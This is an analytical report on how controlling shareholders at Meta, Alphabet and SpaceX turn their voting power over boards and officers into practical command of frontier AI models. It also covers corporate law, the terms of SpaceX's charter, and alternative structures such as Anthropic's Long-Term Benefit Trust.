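# From shareholder votes to operational command over frontier AI systems

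## What it means to command a frontier AI system, and who holds the votes

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Companies train nearly all of these models, and at three of the companies one or two founders hold more than half of the shareholder votes: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet (Google's parent), and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. This majority lets them choose the company's directors, but it doesn't give them direct control of its AI models. Their instructions still have to pass through directors, executives, engineers and technical systems.

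### Operational command

Operational command over a model is the practical ability to have it trained, used inside the company, released, changed or withheld.

In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. To start a run, somebody has to set aside the chips, choose the data and the design, and launch the job. Stopping the run requires somebody with access to the machines. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so somebody can later order a halted run to resume from the last copy.

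Once the weights exist, the company can use the model internally to write code, analyse experiments or help build its successor. This internal deployment needs no public release, and outsiders may never learn of it. The company may also release the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a programming interface, it can still cut off access. If it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, whatever the company's owner decides later.

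A company can change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters the weights, by editing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or by adjusting the filters that screen requests and answers. One engineer may be able to edit the instructions in minutes, while retraining takes longer and requires more people. Withholding a model means denying access to the public, to a particular customer or government, or to parts of the company itself.

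A person can have only some of these powers. For example, someone who can veto a release may be unable to get a model trained. The decisions also require different amounts of cooperation. Training a new frontier model takes many specialists, whereas shutting off a service may take only a few people with the right access.

Operational command requires more than legal authority. A chief executive may have the right to order a release, but has operational command only if someone with working access carries out the order and nobody else can block or reverse it in time. An engineer who can copy the weights has some of the practical ability that command requires, but no legal authority.

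### Shares, directors and officers

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a vote and a claim on the profits, but a share can have one without the other. Voting power is the percentage of all votes that a holder can cast, and it can far exceed the percentage of the company that the holder owns. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX each have Class A stock with one vote per share and Class B stock with ten. Alphabet also has Class C stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them. A person or group with more than half of the voting power is a controlling shareholder.

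Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care, and a controlling shareholder sometimes owes one too. A director elected by a founder's votes must therefore still act for the company as a whole.

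How far that duty restrains anyone depends partly on who can sue. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* describes two restrictions at SpaceX, a Texas corporation. One, which Texas law permits, blocks lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock. The other requires arbitration and bars investors from bringing class actions. Mint mentions a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, which would make 3% of the stock worth at least $45 billion.

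Shareholders decide little of a company's work directly, as the ballot at Meta's annual meeting of 27 May 2026 illustrates. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta's shareholders elected twelve directors, approved the choice of auditor and voted down ten shareholder proposals. Two had AI in their titles. One was for a report on the use of data in the company's AI work, and the other was for a data protection assessment of its chatbots. Both lost heavily, and neither would have started, stopped or altered a model.

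### From votes to model

For a shareholder's votes to end in a change to a model, six things have to hold in order:

1. Votes: the holder has enough of them to elect or remove directors, under whatever rules the company's charter sets.
2. Board: the directors are willing to appoint, instruct or replace the officers as the holder wishes.
3. Officers: the chief executive and the managers below turn the wish into an order to particular teams.
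4. Staff: employees with the necessary skills and access carry out the order.
5. Infrastructure: the chips, data centres, accounts and passwords that they need are available to them.
6. Model: the company holds the weights, and the model behaves as the order intended.

Each link can fail on its own. Directors may refuse because of their fiduciary duty, an officer may stall, engineers may resign, and a model may not respond to retraining as its developers expected. The list describes only the formal route. A founder who is already chief executive can start at the third link because he has nobody to replace. His votes then make the board unlikely to remove him.

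Company filings give the most detail about the upper links in the chain. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, writes that the board oversaw Meta's AI strategy, including investment in talent, the development of frontier models and the expansion of infrastructure. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the full board oversees strategic, financial and execution risks, and its committees divide up the rest. These are the companies' own accounts, written for investors. Even taken at face value, they describe oversight that is several steps removed from deciding whether to start a particular training run or release a particular model.

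### Counting the votes

High-vote shares carry ten votes each, and other voting shares carry one. If high-vote shares make up a fraction *b* of all voting shares, they hold 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the votes, which is more than half when *b* exceeds 1/11. A founder who owns every high-vote share can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined with just over 9% of the voting stock.

Two sets of figures show that Meta's Class B shares had 60.9% of the votes. At the May meeting, holders of 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares took part, in person or by proxy, and Meta put their combined weight at 92.19% of all votes. The Class A shares accounted for 1.76 billion votes and the Class B shares for 3.42 billion, a total of 5.18 billion. Dividing that total by 0.9219 gives about 5.62 billion votes in existence, and the Class B votes were 60.9% of these. Meta's share counts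 for 1 April (2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B) give the same percentage.

Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the Class B shares, mostly through a trust and holding companies. Together with a few Class A shares, they give him 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the stock. His share of the votes present at a meeting is higher because not all other holders take part, and in May it was about 66%.

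One item on the May ballot was a proposal to change the two-class structure itself. It lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion. Meta does not break the result down by holder, but if Zuckerberg cast all his 3.42 billion votes against, as the board recommended, then only about 229 million of the votes against came from anyone else. On that assumption roughly 85% of the other votes, leaving out abstentions, favoured the change. (A separate proposal, to publish results by class of share, failed at the same meeting.)

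Alphabet's founders have a thinner majority, and only when they vote together. On 6 April 2026 the company had 5,823,665,113 Class A shares and 835,779,041 Class B shares, and the Class B shares carried 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes, or 58.9%. Alphabet lists Page with 389,051,160 Class B shares and 27.4% of the votes. Brin has 358,939,978 Class B shares and, with a small number of Class A shares, 25.3% of the votes. Their combined 52.7% of the votes comes from about 11% of the voting stock. If they disagreed, the holders of the remaining 47.3% would decide the vote.

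Their joint majority could shrink in two ways. Class B shares turn into Class A when their owner sells them, so the pair would lose their majority if they sold about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares, a little under a tenth. The company could also dilute them with new stock, but this would take far longer because, on the April figures, it would have to issue roughly 778 million more Class A shares. In June 2026 Alphabet sold 25.5 million Class A shares and the same number of non-voting Class C shares to the public for about $18 billion, with AI infrastructure among the intended uses. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) puts Class B at 58.83% of the votes after the sale, which lowered its share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

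Published figures for Musk's voting power at SpaceX differ, partly because they come from different stages of the company's initial public offering. In April 2026, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held roughly 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity. In May, Mint and Semafor reported 85%, and The Motley Fool 85.1%. The terms were still not final on 1 June, when the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had blanks for his percentages after the offering.

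Two days later, the company supplied the missing figures. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Musk 82.4% of the votes after the sale of 555,555,555 new Class A shares, or 82.3% if the underwriters (the banks that handle the sale) use in full their option to buy 83,333,333 more. He had about 85% before the offering. That earlier figure comes from press accounts of a May filing, and the later ones come from a preliminary prospectus.

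The April figure of 79% fits badly with the 82.4%. New one-vote shares can only lower Musk's percentage, so a count from before the offering should be higher than 82.4%. The Next Web's other number fits better. Class B shares account for 81.1 points of the 82.4%, and Mint puts Musk's holding at around 94% of that class, so Class B as a whole would have about 86% of the votes. With ten votes per Class B share and one per Class A share, Musk's stock comes to about 42% of all shares.

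Fortune (2026) notes that 82.4% of the votes is enough on its own to elect or remove a majority of the board, and that it makes SpaceX a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its governance rules. A few percentage points more or less would not change who wins a vote.

### The posts that the holders occupy

| Holder | Company | Voting power | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 60.8% (April 2026) | Chairman and chief executive |
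| Larry Page | Alphabet | 27.4% (April 2026) | Director and employee |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | 25.3% (April 2026) | Director and employee |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 82.3% to 82.4% (after the June 2026 offering) | Chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer |

Zuckerberg and Musk give orders to engineers at Meta and SpaceX as chief executives, and on paper their boards could remove them from that post. Meta employs Zuckerberg at will, under an offer letter with no fixed term, so the directors could dismiss him on any day. But he would still hold 60.8% of the votes and could use them against those directors at the next election.

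In 2025, according to Mint, Musk argued that he needed more votes at Tesla to feel comfortable building up AI there, because he feared that activist investors would otherwise take over the company. But he wanted "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, the other shareholders could not throw him out, because together they have under 18% of the votes.

Page and Brin are in a different position. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, and John Hennessy, an independent director, chairs the board. Alphabet lists the founders as employee directors on a salary of $1 a year, and counts seven of the ten directors as independent. Page chairs an executive committee whose other members are Brin and Pichai, but it held no meetings in 2025. If the founders wanted something done to a Gemini model and Pichai disagreed, they would formally have to persuade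 the directors to overrule or replace him, or use their votes to change the directors. They may have a much quicker informal route, because both work at the company and an engineer might act on a request from Brin without asking what authority he has to make it.

### Why a rapid takeoff would raise the stakes

Rapid takeoff is a period when AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Nobody has seen one, and researchers disagree on whether one will come and how fast it would be. During a rapid takeoff, a small lead in time could become a much larger lead in capability. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which is a modest advantage at an ordinary pace. If the company's models made its research ten times faster and the rival had nothing comparable, it would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in those three months. The most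 important decision would then probably be how the company deployed its models internally, since that use would drive the speed-up, largely out of public view. Whoever directed it could decide the next model's purpose and safeguards before outsiders had much time to react. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, might also take over work that now needs employees, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse an order. This argument is weaker if rivals speed up at the same rate or a chip shortage holds the leader back, because no single company's models would then pull far ahead.

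## How votes replace a board

Meta and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the State of Delaware's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), the board directs a company's business unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. A founder whose directors refuse to train or release a model therefore can't use his shareholder votes to order it directly. He has to replace the directors, either at the next election or by removing them before their terms end.

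### Removal and election in Delaware

Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. "Cause" means something like serious misconduct, so removal without cause requires no reason. Where some shares carry ten votes, the majority is counted in votes. It must be a majority of all the votes that exist, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove Meta's board alone, with 60.8%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have enough to remove Alphabet's if they act together.

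Rennie explains in *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* that only shareholders can remove a director in Delaware, although some other states let directors do it. If one Meta director opposed Zuckerberg, the other directors could outvote that director but couldn't remove them, whereas Zuckerberg could do so as a shareholder.

Waiting for an election takes longer. A Delaware company can let thirteen months pass between annual meetings, according to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), an article on removal rules. As an example of the ordinary timetable, Alphabet sent out the papers for its 2026 meeting on about 24 April and held it about six weeks later, on 5 June. Shareholders who owned stock on 6 April could vote.

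A sitting director who runs unopposed and loses can also remain on the board. Alphabet requires a nominee to win a majority, but under Delaware law a director stays in office until a successor takes over or the director resigns or is removed. Companies can prevent this by asking directors for a resignation letter that takes effect if they fall short of a set vote, and Delaware allows such a letter to be irrevocable. Shareholders can remove a director under section 141(k) without a resignation letter.

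Some companies make both routes harder with a classified board, which splits the directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years. With three groups, a majority holder normally needs two annual meetings to replace most of the directors, which could take up to 26 months. Shareholders can remove directors of a classified board only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Neither Meta nor Alphabet has a classified board. All of Alphabet's directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them with or without cause. Meta's shareholders elected twelve directors at one meeting in May 2026.

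A Delaware charter can also reserve some board seats for the holders of one class of stock, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. The charter can give certain directors more votes than others. An outsider who wants to know who controls a board therefore has to read the charter as well as count the seats.

### Boards that tried to block removal

Directors who expect to lose their seats may try to change the rules first. A board can often write the company's bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the charter, but two Delaware rulings limit how it can use that power.

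In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, invalidated a VAALCO Energy bylaw that allowed directors to be removed only for cause, because the company had no classified board. The weight-loss company Nutrisystem had a similar bylaw that also required a two-thirds vote. After the VAALCO ruling, Nutrisystem's board dropped the cause requirement but kept the two-thirds vote, and a shareholder sued.

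The argument in that case, *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), was about Section 141(k), which provides that a majority "may" remove directors. Nutrisystem's directors argued that "may" made the section a default, which a bylaw could replace with a higher threshold. They pointed to seven other sections that use "shall" or "must" where the legislature wanted a fixed rule. Vice Chancellor Glasscock rejected this reading. He reasoned that the statute lets a majority choose whether to remove directors, and that the two-thirds bylaw took that power away.

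The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* describes the lawsuit as a way to earn fees from a theoretical violation, noting that Nutrisystem had seen no contest for control in sixteen years of filings. The criticism about fees is fair. But because no board in the case was fighting off a majority holder, the ruling settles what the statute means without showing how a court would handle a real struggle in which directors claimed to be protecting the company.

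The ruling also applies only to bylaws. Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, and the court contrasted that rule with the narrower one for bylaws. The difference matters little for Zuckerberg. A Meta board that turned against him couldn't raise the threshold above his 60.8% by rewriting the bylaws, and changing the charter would normally require a shareholder vote, which couldn't pass without his support.

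### SpaceX's charter

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so section 141(k) doesn't apply to it. Its charter favors its founder more than the Delaware rule would. The current version, SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, took effect on 15 June 2026, the day the company completed its public offering. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) of that date reports that the underwriters bought all their optional shares, which suggests that Elon Musk's voting power is 82.3%, the lower of the two forecasts.

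Under the charter, holders of Class B stock, voting by themselves, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On any board of up to fifty seats, this is the smallest possible majority. Class A and Class B together elect the remaining directors, whom the charter calls Common Stock Directors. Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the board had nine seats, so Class B elects five of them. Musk had 93.6% of the Class B votes before the offering, so he can fill those five seats through that class and the other four through his majority of all votes.

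A majority of the Class B votes can dismiss a Class B director at any time, with or without cause, and a majority of all votes can dismiss a Common Stock director. The same majorities can fill the empty seats. If the shareholders don't act, the remaining directors can fill a vacancy, although only Class B directors can choose a new Class B director. Within a day of the offering, the board used this power to elect Roelof Botha to a vacant Common Stock seat until the next annual meeting, according to SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 16 June. Botha was formerly a managing member of the venture capital firm Sequoia.

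Musk doesn't need a meeting for any of this. The charter allows written consent, which lets shareholders act by signing a document, without prior notice or a vote, if the signers have enough votes to approve the decision at a meeting. Musk could sign one document that removes several directors and names their successors. Federal securities rules on informing shareholders still apply to a listed company and may delay when the change takes effect.

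Musk could also call a special meeting. The charter gives this right to the board, the chairman, the chief executive, the founder and holders of at least half of the voting stock (or the highest percentage that Texas law permits), and in some cases to the president. Musk qualifies in several of these ways, and he would keep the right as founder if he lost his other posts. However, the board can postpone or reschedule a special meeting at any time, even after the notice has gone out. Directors who expected to be removed could use this power to gain time, but not against removal by written consent, which requires no meeting.

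SpaceX requires shareholders to give advance notice of the candidates or business they want to bring to the annual meeting, but it exempts Musk and the people to whom he may pass his high-vote stock. He could therefore wait until the meeting itself to present a rival list of directors.

### What a hostile SpaceX board could do

If the SpaceX directors objected to an order about a Grok model and wanted to keep Musk from replacing them, they could in theory do more than delay. The charter authorises 2.4 billion shares of preferred stock, a separate kind of share whose voting rights the board can set when it issues them, without asking the shareholders. The directors could sell shares with many votes each to a friendly investor. The charter also makes the Class B right to elect directors subject to any rights of stock authorised later, so new preferred stock might come with its own board seats.

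Under this plan, the board would have to create new votes equal to about 65% of all existing votes to push Musk from 82.3% to below half. Nasdaq requires shareholder approval for certain issues of stock that reach 20%, and Musk would decide that vote. The charter separately requires the consent of Class B holders for any amendment that changes the powers of their class, and he could argue that the new stock was such a change. Most importantly, he could dismiss the directors as soon as he heard of the plan, so they would have to find a buyer and complete the sale in secret before he signed a consent removing them.

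Lawsuits are unlikely to decide the outcome. Texas law presumes that the directors and officers of a listed company act in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest, whether they take an action or decline to take it. A claimant has to overcome one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Directors would therefore be well protected whether they gave in to Musk or refused him, but only those who refused could lose their seats for it.

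Shareholders challenging a purge would sue in the Texas Business Court, without a jury. SpaceX's arbitration clause applies only if another court declines to transfer a dispute to the Business Court.

A shareholder with a majority of the votes can elect and remove independent directors too. SpaceX has told investors that it intends to use a controlled company's exemptions from Nasdaq's rules, one of which requires most directors to be independent of management. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026), Meta qualifies for the same exemptions but has kept a majority of independent directors. Independence may well affect how directors judge a proposal, and outsiders with careers elsewhere can resign in public with little harm to themselves. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove Meta's independent directors.

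### Alphabet's majority needs two people

Page and Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes only together, so neither can remove a director alone. To remove a director over Brin's objection, Page would have to add 22.6 points to his own 27.4%, which is about 48% of the votes neither founder holds. Brin would need about 52% of those votes to remove a director over Page's objection. Both would need a larger share of the votes actually cast, because removal requires a majority of all votes and some shareholders don't vote. Holders of about 80% of Meta's Class A shares took part in its May 2026 meeting. With the same turnout among Alphabet's outside holders, Page would have to win 60% of the votes they cast and Brin 65%.

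So one founder's opposition is close to a veto. But if the pension funds, index funds and other investors who hold the rest of the stock voted with Page, a removal could pass even if Brin opposed it.

When nobody can assemble a majority, the sitting directors stay. A split between Page and Brin would therefore strengthen the board and, through it, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If Page wanted to keep an advanced Gemini model inside the company for research, and Brin and Pichai wanted to release it, Page could argue his case as a director. But he could not threaten to remove the other directors unless he first won over a large share of the public shareholders.

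Brin could also agree to one decision and oppose the next. Together the founders could remove all seven independent directors, but each would still need the other to replace anyone after that. Unlike a SpaceX director, who has to satisfy one person, an Alphabet director who loses one founder's confidence can stay on the board with the other's support.

### How a founder loses the majority

A founder who sells high-vote stock loses more votes than the buyer gains, because each ten-vote Class B share becomes a one-vote share on sale. If the founder has *V* of *T* total votes and sells *x* Class B shares, he keeps *V* − 10*x* votes and the total falls to *T* − 9*x*. He holds half the votes when *x* = (*V* − *T*/2) / 5.5. Issuing new one-vote shares has a weaker effect per share, because it adds to *T* and leaves *V* unchanged. The founder loses his majority once the company has issued 2*V* −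 *T* new shares.

| Holder | Part of the high-vote stock whose sale would end the majority | New one-vote shares that would end it, relative to all existing votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 32% (about 110 million shares) | 22% (about 1.2 billion shares) |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 9.5% (about 71 million shares) | 5.5% (about 778 million shares) |
| Elon Musk | about 73% | about 65% |

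Alphabet's two founders would lose their joint majority if either sold all his Class B shares. If Brin sold his, the total number of votes would shrink and Page's share of the vote would rise from 27.4% to 35.5%. If Page sold instead, Brin would have about 33.6%. The remaining founder would be by far the most powerful shareholder, but he would need other investors' support to replace a director.

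Musk has agreed with the underwriters not to sell or transfer any of his shares for 366 days after the offering without Goldman Sachs's consent, apart from certain exceptions. If he sold three-quarters of his high-vote Class B stock after that, he would lose his majority of all votes but could still elect a majority of the board. Class B holders elect five of the nine directors however few Class B shares remain, so he only needs to hold more than half of that class.

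Going by the share counts of 1 May 2026, Musk could keep about 3% of the company's stock, with roughly a fifth of all votes, and still elect most of the directors. Other people then held about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, he would need only slightly more Class B shares of his own and could sell the rest of his stock. The exact number has changed since, because the June charter authorises fewer Class B shares than were outstanding in May. The remaining shareholders, with four-fifths of the votes, would elect four directors, whom the five Class B directors could outvote.

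The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and his board from an association of pension funds and other large investors, specifically objects to this feature. The council accepts that founder-led companies can create a great deal of value, but it wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a public offering unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend them. It argues that permanent control entrenches managers and harms the company's long-term value. SpaceX completed its offering without any such time limit. A seven-year limit would have let the extra votes last until 2033, which is perhaps a long time in AI.

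Musk can also vote stock that he has not yet earned. His holding includes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which become fully his only if he and the company meet performance and other conditions. Even if he forfeited all of them, he would have roughly 80% of the votes, based on the May figures.

The charter prevents Musk from selling his votes separately from his stock. If he signed a binding agreement giving an outsider control over how he votes certain Class B shares, the charter would treat it as a transfer and convert those shares to one-vote stock. He can borrow against his shares as long as he continues to vote them, but a lender who seized them would normally receive one-vote stock. A hostile buyer or creditor could therefore deprive Musk of his extra votes without gaining them.

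### Death, divorce and incapacity

Class B shares keep their ten votes when Musk transfers them to a spouse, former spouse, domestic partner, parent, grandparent, descendant, sibling or sibling's descendant, or to many kinds of trust and companies that these people own. A divorce or an inheritance could therefore divide the high-vote stock among several relatives without reducing its votes. Together they would have Musk's power over the board, but like Page and Brin they would have to agree on how to use it, and there would be more people who might disagree. They could agree to vote as a bloc, but unless the board approved the agreement, they would have to disclose it, accept no payment for it, and either limit it to a year or let each member withdraw at any time.

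Just after a founder's death, control depends more on who holds the shares of record than on who the heirs are. On 1 May the Elon Musk Revocable Trust, with Musk as trustee, held 3.79 billion Class B shares, about two-thirds of the class. Together with its Class A shares, these would give the trust around 61% of all votes after the offering, so a trustee who succeeded Musk could choose the whole board alone. The charter lets such a trust keep its extra votes per share if the trustee is a relative or a professional trustee, such as a bank's trust department. The trust's terms determine who succeeds Musk as trustee, and shareholders have no say.

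Some of Musk's rights would not pass to his heirs. The charter defines "Founder" as Musk personally, so an heir could not call a special meeting as Founder, although holding half of the voting stock would usually be enough to call one.

The charter has no clause on incapacity, so if Musk were unable to act, it would not transfer his votes to anyone else or convert them to ordinary votes. The shares in a trust would go unvoted until there was a new trustee, and a dispute over whether he was still competent might leave nobody with clear authority to sign a consent. Until someone had that authority, the existing directors would stay in control. Something similar could happen at Meta, since Zuckerberg also holds most of his stock through a trust and holding companies.

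### Companies where ordinary shares don't choose the board majority

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a special class of stock, Class T, that only its Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter after a funding round to create Class T so that the Trust could elect and remove directors.

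This power grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the schedule for a five-member board. The Trust would first elect one director, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached funding milestones. After the last step, investors who owned all of Anthropic's ordinary stock would elect only two of the five directors. They also couldn't dismiss the other three without cause, because Delaware law gives that right to the class that elected them.

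Class T and SpaceX's Class B stock work in much the same way legally. Each lets its holders elect a majority of the board, regardless of how other shareholders vote. But a Class B holder can also run the company and profit from it, while Anthropic designed the Trust so that its trustees would do neither. Someone who bought up Anthropic's ordinary stock to control Claude would not gain control of the board.

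The trustees also have no authority to order a training run or stop a release. Anthropic describes their work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders on how to maximise the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. If the trustees disliked a decision, they would have to replace directors, as a controlling shareholder would, and rely on the new ones to act. The five trustees would also have to reach agreement first, which may make the Trust slower to act than a single founder and harder for one person to misuse.

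The arrangement may change when Anthropic sells shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) said it was unknown whether the Trust would keep its status and whether a dual-class share structure would give control to two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Founder control through dual-class shares would bring Anthropic closer to Meta's model.

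When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and replace the directors of the new for-profit company. So investors can own most of the stock without being able to choose the board, and anyone seeking control through formal channels would have to start with the people who govern the Foundation.

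## How a board majority becomes control of the officers

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* leaves management to the board, so a founder who has filled the board with allies still has no legal right, as a shareholder, to order staff to halt a training run. An order to train or withhold a model carries the company's authority when it comes from an officer acting within the powers the board has granted.

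A few directors, however, can be enough to replace the chief executive. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Seven of Meta's twelve directors could therefore hold a meeting, and four of them could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive. Directors can also act without a meeting if all consent in writing, so a newly installed board of allies could replace a chief executive on its first day.

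### Gorman v. Salamone

John Gorman could vote a majority of both classes of stock in Westech Capital, a financial holding company based in Austin, Texas, and incorporated in Delaware. He tried to remove its chief executive, Gary Salamone, without going through the board. According to *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ, a voting agreement prevented Gorman from electing a majority of the directors. The agreement also gave the chief executive a board seat, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) explains, and required the shareholders who had signed it to vote him off the board if he lost the job. Dismissing Salamone as an officer would therefore also open up a board seat.

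On 7 July 2014 Gorman signed a written consent that amended the company's bylaws. The amendment let shareholders remove any officer, with or without cause, and choose the replacement. It also required the board to carry out the removal immediately if necessary. Gorman used it the same day to dismiss Salamone, make himself chief executive and name Craig Biddle to the board seat he had just vacated. Salamone refused to recognise any of this and went on running the company.

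Gorman then tried the ordinary method, a board vote. During a board call on 2 February 2015, he and another director, Terrence Ford, moved to dismiss Salamone. Salamone and two other directors voted to adjourn before the motion came to a vote. Gorman and Ford reconvened on a separate line and voted to remove Salamone.

Vice Chancellor Noble (2015) rejected both attempts in *Gorman v. Salamone*. Gorman had relied on section 142, which lets bylaws settle how a company selects its officers and how long they serve but does not specify who may remove them. Shareholders also have a general power to write bylaws. Noble held that they can use it to regulate how a board makes decisions, but not to make business decisions themselves. He treated the dismissal of a chief executive as a business decision, because a board with no control over that post could hardly set a long-term strategy.

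He also objected that the bylaw might force directors to breach their fiduciary duties by carrying out a removal they thought would harm the company. It could also start an endless loop, in which the shareholders replaced an officer, the board replaced the replacement, and the shareholders began again. The vote on the separate line failed because Westech had at least four directors, and two of four is not a majority.

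In a footnote, Noble suggested that a majority shareholder should use his votes to "reconstitute the board" if he wants to and can. Gorman couldn't, because of the voting agreement. The ruling matters little to a majority holder without such an agreement, since he can replace the directors and have them dismiss the officer. It matters more to shareholders who have plenty of votes but can't choose most of the directors. For example, once Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of five directors, the ordinary shareholders couldn't bypass the Trust by passing a bylaw that let them dismiss the chief executive. But this is a trial court's ruling, and Noble left open whether extraordinary circumstances might justify shareholders stepping in.

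The case also shows how much an officer gains by already holding the post. The first lawsuits over Westech's board began in August 2013, and nearly two years later Salamone was still there. Early on, the court had issued a status quo order, a temporary ruling on who runs a company while judges decide who its lawful directors are. Such orders usually leave the incumbents in place, and Noble's own order in 2015 kept Salamone on the board as chairman. Gorman alleged that Salamone had meanwhile breached another order by causing Westech to pay more than $200,000 to himself and others. Noble postponed that question because it depended on whether a different director had resigned.

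A similar fight at an AI company could leave a disputed chief executive in charge of its models for months. Status quo orders often forbid transactions outside the ordinary course of business. But releasing a model is arguably part of an AI developer's ordinary business, so a judge who wanted to prevent a release would probably have to forbid it expressly.

### Powers reserved in a charter

Gorman might have succeeded if he had been able to put the same rule in the charter. Under section 141(a), a charter can transfer powers from the board to someone else. Hodgson Russ advises companies that want a shareholder to be able to dismiss officers to put that right in the charter. A charter could presumably also give a named person the final decision on releasing a model.

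SpaceX has used a reserved power to protect its chief executive from removal by the board. Its May 2026 registration statement, quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), requires approval by a majority of the Class B votes to remove Elon Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Fortune (2026) and a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, describe the same rule. Musk has most of the Class B votes, so he could block his own removal.

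SpaceX's directors have less power to remove their chief executive than Meta's do. If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, he would be out of the job until he had replaced enough directors to be reappointed. At SpaceX, Musk would remain chief executive even if all the other directors agreed that he should go.

The passage of the registration statement doesn't list Musk's third post, chief technical officer, which the board could perhaps take from him. The board could also try to leave him in office with less authority, for instance by resolving that no Grok model may be released without its approval. But he could then dismiss the five Class B directors, so such a resolution would last only as long as he tolerated it.

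The rule counts only Class B votes, so Musk would still be protected in his post after a large sale of his stock, just as he would still be able to elect most of the directors.

Three officials responsible for large public pension funds objected before the offering. They were Levine and DiNapoli, the comptrollers of New York City and New York State, and Frost, the head of CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund. Their *Letter to SpaceX re IPO* calls the structure more restrictive than those of Meta and Alphabet, and says Musk is "essentially" unfireable without his own consent. The officials relied on press reports, but the published clause supports their claim about the chief executive's post. The gap between SpaceX and Meta is narrower than the letter implies, however, because Zuckerberg could use his votes to reverse a dismissal by Meta's directors, though he would have to do so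 publicly.

### Contracts that give a shareholder a veto

A founder can also obtain power over officers by contract. Kenneth Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), he had 96.8% of the votes and an agreement that required the board to get his approval for major decisions. A veto like this lets a majority holder stop a decision, instead of having to replace the directors after they make it. The contract can also remain in force after the founder loses his majority.

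A firefighters' pension fund from West Palm Beach sued in March 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that much of the agreement was invalid. Vice Chancellor Laster held that eighteen requirements for Moelis's prior approval violated section 141(a), as did clauses that obliged the board to act in certain ways, according to his summary in a later case, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026). In the 2024 opinion, he described the dispute as a conflict between common market practice and the text of the statute, and said the statute had to prevail.

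Delaware's legislature changed the statute within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company make contracts with current or future shareholders despite section 141(a). The company may promise not to do certain things, or to do them only with the consent of a named person or body. It may also promise that it, or particular people, will do certain things. The contract can't contradict the charter or include a term that Delaware law would forbid in a charter.

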